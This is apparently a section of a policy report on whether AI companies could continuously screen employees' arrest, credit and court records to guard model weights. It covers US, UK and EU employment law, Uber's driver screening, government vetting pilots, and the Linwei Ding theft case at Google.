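The larger obstacle is that section 432.7 of the Labor Code forbids an employer to seek "from any source whatsoever" a record of an arrest that did not result in conviction. It also forbids using such a record to decide on hiring, promotion, dismissal or any other condition of employment. The exceptions are for police jobs, some health-care jobs and employers that the law requires to run criminal checks, so they do not cover a voluntary security programme at an AI company.

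The section lets an employer ask about an arrest while the person is on bail or released to await trial. But in *Pitman v. City of Oakland* (1988), a state appeal court extended the ban on using arrests to pending charges, reasoning that allowing their use would undermine the presumption of innocence. *News of an Employee's Arrest or Pending Criminal Charges Poses a Dilemma*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, adds that an employee's claim is premature until the criminal case ends without a conviction.

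These rules leave it unclear whether an employer may monitor arrests. Another state provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets screening firms report an arrest while judgment is pending but not once they learn that no conviction followed. That suggests legislators expected some employers to receive reports of pending arrests. But a company that subscribes to alerts for every new arrest will collect some that don't lead to a conviction, and section 432.7 bans seeking those records as well as using them. No published decision appears to settle whether a standing subscription breaks the ban.

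Convictions are easier to use, and a guilty plea or verdict counts as one even before sentencing. California's Fair Chance Act requires an employer that wants to act on a conviction to weigh the offence against the particular job, give preliminary notice, and allow at least five business days for a reply. State regulations define the "applicants" protected by the act to include existing employees whose criminal history is reviewed because of a change in policy or practice. Introducing monitoring for current staff is such a change, so a company that does this should probably follow the procedure for them too.

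Employers cannot safely avoid these limits by hiring people outside California. In July 2026 a state appeal court ruled for Alation, a California software company that had dismissed an employee in Utah after an arrest in Florida. CDF Labor Law's *The Long Arm of the California Labor Code* (2026) says that the court refused to apply the arrest limits even though California-based HR staff had decided on the dismissal. Fliegel and Simons's *California Court Answers the Question* gives details that make the ruling look narrower. The two people who made the decision were in Illinois at the time, although one normally worked from a home in California. A third person, in California, gave "input" that the arbitrator did not consider substantive. The result might have been different if managers in San Francisco had made the decision.

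### Credit checks in California

AI companies have a much stronger legal case for checking employees' credit. California generally bans employment credit checks, but section 1024.5 of the Labor Code makes exceptions for certain positions. The most relevant exception, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1024.5*, covers positions with access to confidential or proprietary information that is valuable because others do not know it and that the employer makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Unpublished model weights (the numbers that a trained AI system runs on) and secret training methods would very likely qualify as such information.

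Whether the exception applies depends on the employee's position. It probably covers an engineer who can copy the model weights, but not a receptionist with no access to them. Access to weights that the company has already released to the public could not justify a check. A separate exception covers managers.

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1785.20.5* requires the employer, before each request for a credit report, to give written notice, identify the exact exception it relies on, name the source of the report and offer a free copy. The federal rules still apply. The exception lifts only the ban on checking, so a company that found an engineer in debt would still have to decide what the debt had to do with the job, with only thin evidence linking debt to betrayal.

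### New York

New York's credit rules are now similar to California's. New York City has restricted employment credit checks since 2015, and a state law signed in December 2025 extended restrictions to the rest of the state on 18 April 2026. Both laws cover current employees as well as applicants, with exceptions for non-clerical staff who have regular access to trade secrets or national security information, and for people who can change the security systems that protect an employer's networks.

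The city's definition of trade secrets excludes handbooks, policies and customer lists. The city's ban on credit checks also covers asking employees about their debts, bankruptcies or liens, so a company can't replace a forbidden check with a questionnaire.

New York gives employers more freedom than California to act on arrests. State law forbids employers from acting on an arrest that ended in the person's favour, but not on one that is still pending. In New York City, an employer that wants to act on a pending charge, or on a conviction that arose during employment, must first assess the seriousness of the alleged offence, how it relates to the job, the employee's age at the time and any evidence of good conduct. The employer must give the employee this assessment in writing and allow at least five business days for a reply. It can put the employee on unpaid leave for a reasonable time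 during this process.

New York's Article 23-A lets an employer take adverse action over an older conviction only if the offence is directly related to the job or employing the person would pose an unreasonable risk to people or property. For current employees, it covers only convictions that preceded the job, so people convicted later have less protection outside New York City. The state's Clean Slate Act also seals most misdemeanour convictions after three years and many felony convictions after eight, if the person does not reoffend. The courts have until November 2027 to seal the backlog of eligible convictions.

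### Discrimination, health, private life and polygraphs

Federal discrimination law applies even where a state has no special rule on arrests or credit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission says in its guidance that an arrest alone does not prove wrongdoing, and that blanket exclusions can unlawfully disadvantage some racial groups. In 2025, following a presidential order, the commission stopped pursuing cases based only on such unequal effects, but employees can still sue. A company that monitored only its Chinese-born engineers for foreign contacts would run a more direct risk, because it would be treating employees differently by national origin.

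Disability law limits how an employer may follow up on an alert. An employer may ask an employee for medical information only if the question relates to the job and serves a business need. An arrest for drunk driving does not automatically justify asking about a diagnosis of alcoholism. The Defense Department's 2014 notice allowed continuous evaluation records to include information on drug and alcohol use, but did not authorise checks of health records.

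An automated financial rule could also lead an employer to break federal law, which forbids private employers to dismiss somebody solely because they have gone bankrupt. New York also protects lawful political and recreational activity outside work, and California's constitutional right to privacy applies against private employers. Neither protection bars employers from checking court records, but both make broad searches of employees' private lives harder to defend. A unionised company may have to bargain with the union before it introduces a monitoring programme.

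Intelligence agencies often add a polygraph test, which most private employers can't do. A 1988 federal law bans such tests with narrow exceptions, one of which covers an investigation into a specific economic loss when the employer reasonably suspects the employee. California also bars private employers from requiring a test as a condition of employment (Counsel Stack, *California § 432.2*).

### The UK and the European Union

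An AI company with a London office would need a different programme there. Any UK employer can ask for a basic criminal-record certificate, which shows convictions that the law still requires a person to disclose. It does not show arrests. Employers can get more detailed certificates, and use the service for rechecking them, only for listed kinds of work, such as jobs with children.

UK data protection law covers allegations as well as convictions, so a company that collected arrest reports from local news or a data seller would need a specific legal ground and would have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate. Regular checks on a few people with access to model weights would be easier to justify than checks on the whole workforce. It is also a crime to make an employee use their own data-access rights to obtain a police record for the employer.

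In the EU, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows the processing of criminal-record data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. Consent alone is not enough, and regulators usually doubt that employees give it freely. National rules vary, so one form for all European offices would not work.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this strictly in 2024. The television company Endemol Shine had asked a Finnish court to tell it orally about any criminal proceedings against a competition contestant. The Court of Justice held that even a spoken answer counted as processing under the regulation, and that a court could not disclose such information without requiring the person asking to show a specific interest. That ruling leaves little room for the American model, in which a firm gathers court records in bulk and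 sells alerts.

### An arrest in San Francisco

Suppose police arrest an engineer on a Monday night after a fight outside a bar in San Francisco. The engineer works for an AI company and can copy its unpublished model weights. On Tuesday morning the company's screening firm sends it an alert listing the engineer's name, the booking date and the suspected offense, assault. Assume that the engineer gave valid consent to monitoring and that the company's subscription to these alerts is lawful, which is not certain in California.

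| Possible response | Position in California |
|---|---|
| Check that the alert concerns the right person | Allowed |
| Ask the engineer about the arrest | Allowed if the engineer is on bail or released to await trial |
| Examine company logs for misconduct at work | Generally allowed, under a clear monitoring policy |
| Apply the normal attendance rules | Probably allowed |
| Suspend access to the weights, with full pay | Unsettled |
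| Dismiss the engineer because of the arrest | Unlawful if no conviction follows |

Bloomberg Law recommends verifying alerts independently and restricting who receives them, so the company should first confirm the engineer's identity and limit the alert to the few people who need it. If police have released the engineer with no case to answer, the company should not ask about the arrest, because the exception for bail and pending trial no longer applies.

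An employer may investigate the conduct behind an arrest. According to Littler, published cases uphold its right to do so and to discipline the employee over what it finds, including what the employee admits. If the arrest was for a fight with a colleague after a work event, witnesses at the company could support a decision that doesn't depend on the arrest record. If the fight was with a stranger, the company will probably learn little that is relevant to the security of its model weights. The company would have to conduct a genuine investigation, because merely repeating the police report would amount to using the arrest.

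The company's strongest security interest is in cutting off access while it investigates. For police officers, section 432.7 bars an employer from deciding any condition of employment "other than paid administrative leave" based on an arrest report alone. That wording suggests that legislators saw paid leave as a condition of employment, which is bad for private employers because the exception does not cover them. Moving the engineer to other work for a week, on the same pay and title, might not count as a change in conditions, but there is no clear authority on this.

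Federal notice rules also complicate the timing of a suspension. If restricting access is an adverse action, the company must first give the engineer a copy of the alert, which would warn someone who might be about to steal the weights. A company could reduce its need for emergency suspensions with an access policy that does not depend on arrests, such as requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights.

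If the company dismisses the engineer on Wednesday and prosecutors later drop the charge, the engineer can sue under section 432.7. A guilty plea or verdict would defeat that claim. The minimum damages are $200, or $500 for an intentional violation, but the court can triple the engineer's actual losses for an intentional violation and add legal fees. That could be a large sum for a highly paid engineer who was out of work for a year. San Francisco's fair-chance ordinance also requires employers to give notice and a chance to respond before acting on an unresolved arrest.

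The company would have more options if the police had arrested the engineer for trying to sell its code. It still could not rely on the arrest record, but the alert could prompt it to search its own logs that morning for copying. If it found any, it could suspend the engineer's access and dismiss them for the copying, whatever happened in the criminal case. It could also hire an outside investigator without new consent, because both federal and California law relax that requirement for suspected misconduct.

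## What an AI company could copy in practice

An AI company could reproduce the government's monitoring in three ways. It could buy alerts from commercial vendors with its employees' consent, which any US employer can try today within the limits on consent, credit and arrest records. It could get a facility clearance, in which case the government would monitor only the staff who work with classified information. Or it could persuade lawmakers to pass new legislation opening official records to the industry.

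### Buying alerts

Vendors gave Luckey and colleagues estimates of $0.20 to $5 per employee per month for continuous evaluation. The price depended on which records the vendor searched, what triggered an alert, how often it reported and whether its own analysts monitored the results. An in-depth report on an employee who had set off an alert cost another $15 to $30.

For a firm with 5,000 staff, the monitoring would cost between $12,000 and $300,000 a year. It would probably pay towards the upper end, because vendors charge less per person for larger groups and the government's groups include hundreds of thousands of people. These prices come from a 2019 study, so current prices could be quite different. Even $300,000 is about the cost of employing one or two people, so the price of the data is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

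One vendor, Thomson Reuters Special Services, searches public records and other open sources, while another, the credit bureau TransUnion, looks for changes in people's financial behaviour. TransUnion told the RAND team that financial information was critical, partly because its own analysis of the 2016 contractor clearance cases had found money problems to be by far the most common reason for denial. That is evidence of why adjudicators deny clearances, but it doesn't show whether people with money problems are more likely to steal secrets.

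### Uber's monitoring of its drivers

Uber has published more about its continuous screening than most private companies. Axios' *Uber begins monitoring U.S. driver background checks continuously* (2018) reports that the company began testing a commercial feed of new criminal charges that July and removed 25 drivers within about two weeks.

The later totals are much larger. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Uber removed more than 40,000 drivers after extra screening in 2017 and 2018. Fortune (2022) put removals through ongoing screening at about 80,000 when Uber's second safety report came out. Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* gives a running total of more than 185,000, which includes removals from both the yearly criminal and driving-record checks and the feed of new charges.

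These figures show that a private company can run such checks on a very large workforce, but they don't give a yield. They accumulated over years as drivers joined and left, and they combine traffic offences with crimes. Traffic offences may well make up most of the total, since Nilles (2026) reports in *How We Keep Our Platform Safe* that about 70 percent of the applicants Uber rejects fail at the driving-record stage. The totals also don't show how many alerts concerned the wrong person or how many charges ended in a conviction.

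Uber checks its drivers to protect passengers, and the records it uses bear directly on that. A drunk-driving charge, for example, is evidence of how somebody drives. An AI company would be looking for people who might copy its model weights, and few engineers will ever have been charged with anything similar.

This also makes it harder to copy Uber's response. Uber cuts off any driver charged with or convicted of an offence on its disqualifying list, even if the case is still pending. An AI company would have to write its own list. Computer intrusion and theft of trade secrets would belong on it, but hardly anyone would have been charged with either. Assault and drunk driving are more common but are weak evidence of whether an engineer will keep a secret.

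Uber's system has gaps even for its own purpose. Nilles, the company's head of safety for the Americas, says that confirming a record often means sending a person to one of about 3,200 county courthouses, and that state laws restrict what the screening firms can report. In a letter to Uber, Representative Dingell (2026) cited New York Times reports that the checks often fail to remove potentially dangerous drivers.

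### The pilots' rates in a firm of 5,000

The table applies the government's rates to a firm with 5,000 staff.

| Government result | Rate | In a firm of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts before screening, 2014–17 pilot | 2.5 per 100 people | 125 alerts |
| People with a valid alert, 2014–17 pilot | 0.36% | 18 people |
| Revocation, condition or warning, 2014–17 pilot | 0.012% | fewer than 1 person |
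| People flagged, beta test of 2004–05 | 3% | 150 people |
| Any action by an adjudicator, beta test | 0.7% | 35 people |
| Actionable alerts, continuous vetting in 2026 | about 4.5 a year per 100 people | 225 alerts a year |

The 18 people and the 150 come from different stages of the process. The 18 are those left after analysts discarded most of the alerts, and they would appear over roughly a year. The 150 are everyone the rules flagged in a single sweep, before an adjudicator had looked at them. A firm that planned its staffing around 18 cases would underestimate its workload, because somebody has to sort through about 125 alerts to find them. If each alert took two hours, that would be about six weeks' work for one person. In a firm this small, the number of people with valid alerts could also vary by chance from about 10 to 27.

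An AI company could lawfully use fewer sources than the pilots did, so its checks should turn up less. Many AI engineers are also well paid, so they may have fewer unpaid debts than the soldiers and officials in the pilots. Engineers who recently moved to the United States would have few American court or credit records, so a clean result on them would mean very little.

On the other hand, the company's staff have never gone through a clearance investigation. A first sweep could turn up many years of problems, including some that a hiring check missed. At the 10.7 percent rate from the full investigations in the Homeland Security pilot, the sweep would flag 535 people. Matching by name instead of fingerprints would add false alerts.

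An unreported arrest or debt would also be less significant at an AI company. Most private employees have no duty to report either one, so nearly every alert would be new to the company, and the employee's silence would not be a sign of dishonesty.

State limits on credit checks might also stop the firm from checking all 5,000 staff. If only 1,000 held jobs where the checks were allowed, the pilots' rates would give about 4 people with valid alerts or 30 people flagged.

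The company would have to decide what to do about each alert without adjudicators, the 13 guidelines or an independent body to review its decisions. A manager with no training and no written standard might be harsher than the pilots' adjudicators, or ignore an alert about a valued engineer. The company could set up a small panel outside the employee's chain of management and give the employee a right to reply, but the panel would still work for the company.

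### A facility clearance

A facility clearance is an official finding that a company may have access to classified information. It would bring in the government's monitoring, with its fuller records and its adjudicators, but a company can't get one just because it has valuable secrets. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires classified access. DCSA then examines the company's ownership and any foreign influence over it.

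Some people must hold clearances whatever their daily work, including the senior manager in charge, the security officer who runs the programme and the official responsible for insider threats. The company puts forward other employees only if they need classified information for a contract. Federal rules require contractors to keep that number to a minimum and forbid them to build up a reserve of cleared staff. If 100 of a company's 5,000 employees worked on a classified project, the government would monitor those 100 and a handful of managers.

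The other 4,900 would fall outside the system even if they could copy the company's most valuable model. The government's authority to check people comes from their eligibility for classified access or a sensitive post, and from the releases they sign. A commercial model's weights are normally a trade secret, not classified information, so access to them doesn't make an engineer eligible. The government could classify a particular model, but the company could then hardly sell it to the public.

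Citizenship is another limit, because normally only US citizens can hold a clearance and AI companies employ many non-citizens. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access for a specific task, but that exception is too narrow to cover a research department.

A company with a facility clearance may also learn less about its cleared employees than it hopes. Its security manager should get a report on each valid alert, but the long-delayed federal policy on sharing such information with contractors was still unsigned in March 2026. The company has a clearer duty to report adverse information about these employees to the government.

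The company learns if the government suspends or revokes an employee's clearance, because it must take that person off classified work. It then decides whether the person should also lose access to model weights, under ordinary employment law and possibly without knowing the full reason for the suspension or revocation.

Several AI companies do classified work for US agencies, so part of their workforce is presumably already under continuous vetting. This protects the government's information, but it protects the companies' own secrets only where the same people handle both.

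### A statute for the industry

Special legislation lets nuclear plant operators check workers against FBI criminal records. The Atomic Energy Act requires operators to fingerprint anyone who will have unescorted access to a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends the prints to the FBI and passes any criminal record back to the operator. The commission's rules add a credit check, a psychological assessment and observation by supervisors. They also require staff to report their own arrests, and operators to offer a review to anyone they refuse access.

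Even so, the rules require operators to repeat the criminal and credit checks only every five years, or every three for some sensitive jobs, so the system is closer to periodic reinvestigation than to continuous evaluation. To get prompt alerts, an industry also needs the FBI to keep its employees' fingerprints and report later arrests, as the Rap Back service does.

For AI companies, Congress would have to pass a law that did several things:

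- defined which companies and which jobs it covered
- authorised the FBI to release criminal records to those employers, or to an agency acting for them
- let the FBI keep the prints and send notice of new arrests for as long as the person held the job
- gave employees a way to correct a record and challenge a decision
- settled whether the federal rule overrode state limits on the use of arrests

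The last item could matter most in California. A law that required the checks would probably help employers there more than one that merely allowed them, because the state's exceptions favour employers with a legal duty to check. But even a broad law on FBI files would not give employers access to the Treasury's suspicious activity reports or the government's border records. Congress would have to open those separately, and it would be much harder to justify showing an employer what banks had reported about its engineers.

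A state could act without waiting for Congress. A 1972 federal law lets states require FBI checks for particular jobs or licences if the US attorney general approves the state's statute. The results generally have to go to a government agency rather than directly to a private employer. California would therefore have to name an agency to receive the records of AI staff and decide who was fit for the work, which would come close to licensing them.

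If such a law simply told AI companies to "conduct background checks," they could go on buying the same commercial reports as before. Background checks on ride-hailing drivers, for example, vary in type. GAO's *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety* (2024) found that 45 states and Washington, D.C. required criminal background checks on prospective drivers. GAO reported in July 2026 that state or local law determines whether those are FBI fingerprint checks or name searches by private firms.

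Uber opposes fingerprint checks, arguing that the databases mainly record arrests and are often incomplete or out of date. Nilles calls name-based checks "just as accurate, more complete, and much fairer", but gives no error rates for either. The missing outcomes are a serious problem, but a good system could use fingerprints to establish identity and court files to find out how each case ended.

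### What AI companies and governments do now

AI companies have published far more about guarding their systems than about checking their employees' outside records. Google's practice is unusually well documented because prosecutors had to show that it protected its secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the company logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to people whose work required them, and limited network access for staff travelling to countries such as China and Iran. It also compared where employees used their badges with where they logged in. The indictment lists no continuing check of credit, court or arrest records among these measures.

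When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it likewise described technical controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. Companies may well run undisclosed outside checks, but none of the leading AI developers appears to have published results that could be compared with those from the pilots or Uber.

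Governments have asked AI companies to protect model weights but haven't given them access to the official records used to check clearance holders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft from inside or outside the company. It does not require continuous checks on staff or give companies access to official files. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on federal agencies to work with AI developers against insider threats, among other risks, but it can't change who is allowed to see FBI records.

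The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, goes a little further by including background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights. The code is voluntary, so it probably does not provide the legal authority that EU data protection law requires for an employer to handle criminal records.

The US government has also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. It made the promise while accusing China of copying American models on a large scale by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. This sharing might in principle extend to a warning about a particular employee, but that would be very different from routine access to records on everyone.

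### Whether records would have exposed Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the chips and software that the company uses to train large AI models. He uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and May 2023. During that time he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On the theft counts, Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison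 for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The table lists the main warning signs and where each one could be found. The dates come from the indictment, except the company's registration date, which comes from The Wire China's account of the trial.

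| Sign | Date | Where it could be found | Would US credit and court checks show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uploads to a personal account | May 2022 | Google's logs | No |
| Job offer from a Beijing company | June 2022 | Private messages | No |
| Five-month stay in China | October 2022 to March 2023 | Border records | No |
| Registration of Ding's own company in Shanghai | October 2023 | Chinese company records | No |
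| Pitch to investors in Beijing | November 2023 | The audience and the organiser's write-up | No |
| Badge in use in California while Ding was in China | December 2023 | Google's badge and login data | No |

The public accounts mention no earlier arrest or bad debt, so a commercial service like the one Uber uses would very probably have found nothing, no matter how often it ran.

The government's wider checks might have picked up the long stay in China, but too late to stop much of the theft. By the end of July 2022 Ding had already uploaded 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, The Wire China reports, and Ding flew to China three months later. An alert in November 2022 could have prevented some of the remaining uploads if it had led somebody to search the logs. But a facility clearance would not have put Ding under those checks, because Ding is a Chinese national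 and worked on Google's commercial technology.

Google's logs contained the evidence, but nobody acted on it for 19 months. Ding copied text and screenshots into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the labels the company's software relied on to spot confidential documents. The uploads were also easier to miss because of the volume of data, with one system recording about three trillion data points on employees a day and another about six million uploads and downloads. As with a credit file, someone still has to write a rule that picks out the right entry in a log.

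On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. An investigator held a video call with Ding, who was in China. Ding denied planning to leave and signed a statement that all copies were gone, and the investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern had been scanning Ding's badge at an office in California. Google had a signal designed to catch mismatches between badge scans and logins, but it failed to flag this one.

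Google reopened the case because someone outside the company told it about the Beijing pitch. It then suspended Ding's access, searched the old logs and quickly found the earlier uploads. The Next Web credits Google with detecting the theft, which is fair for the December files but not for the much larger set before them. The delay also mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer after the investigator had closed the first inquiry. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* dates that download to less than two weeks before Ding's resignation on 26 December.

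Outside information was therefore decisive, but it was not the kind that the pilots tested or that background-screening firms usually sell. The organiser of the Beijing event had published a write-up that named Ding as the founder of a company and described his work at Google. An investigator who had searched for Ding's name in Chinese in early December might have found it and kept the case open. Searching for one person whose uploads had already prompted questions would take little effort and would not require monitoring other employees' debts and arrests.
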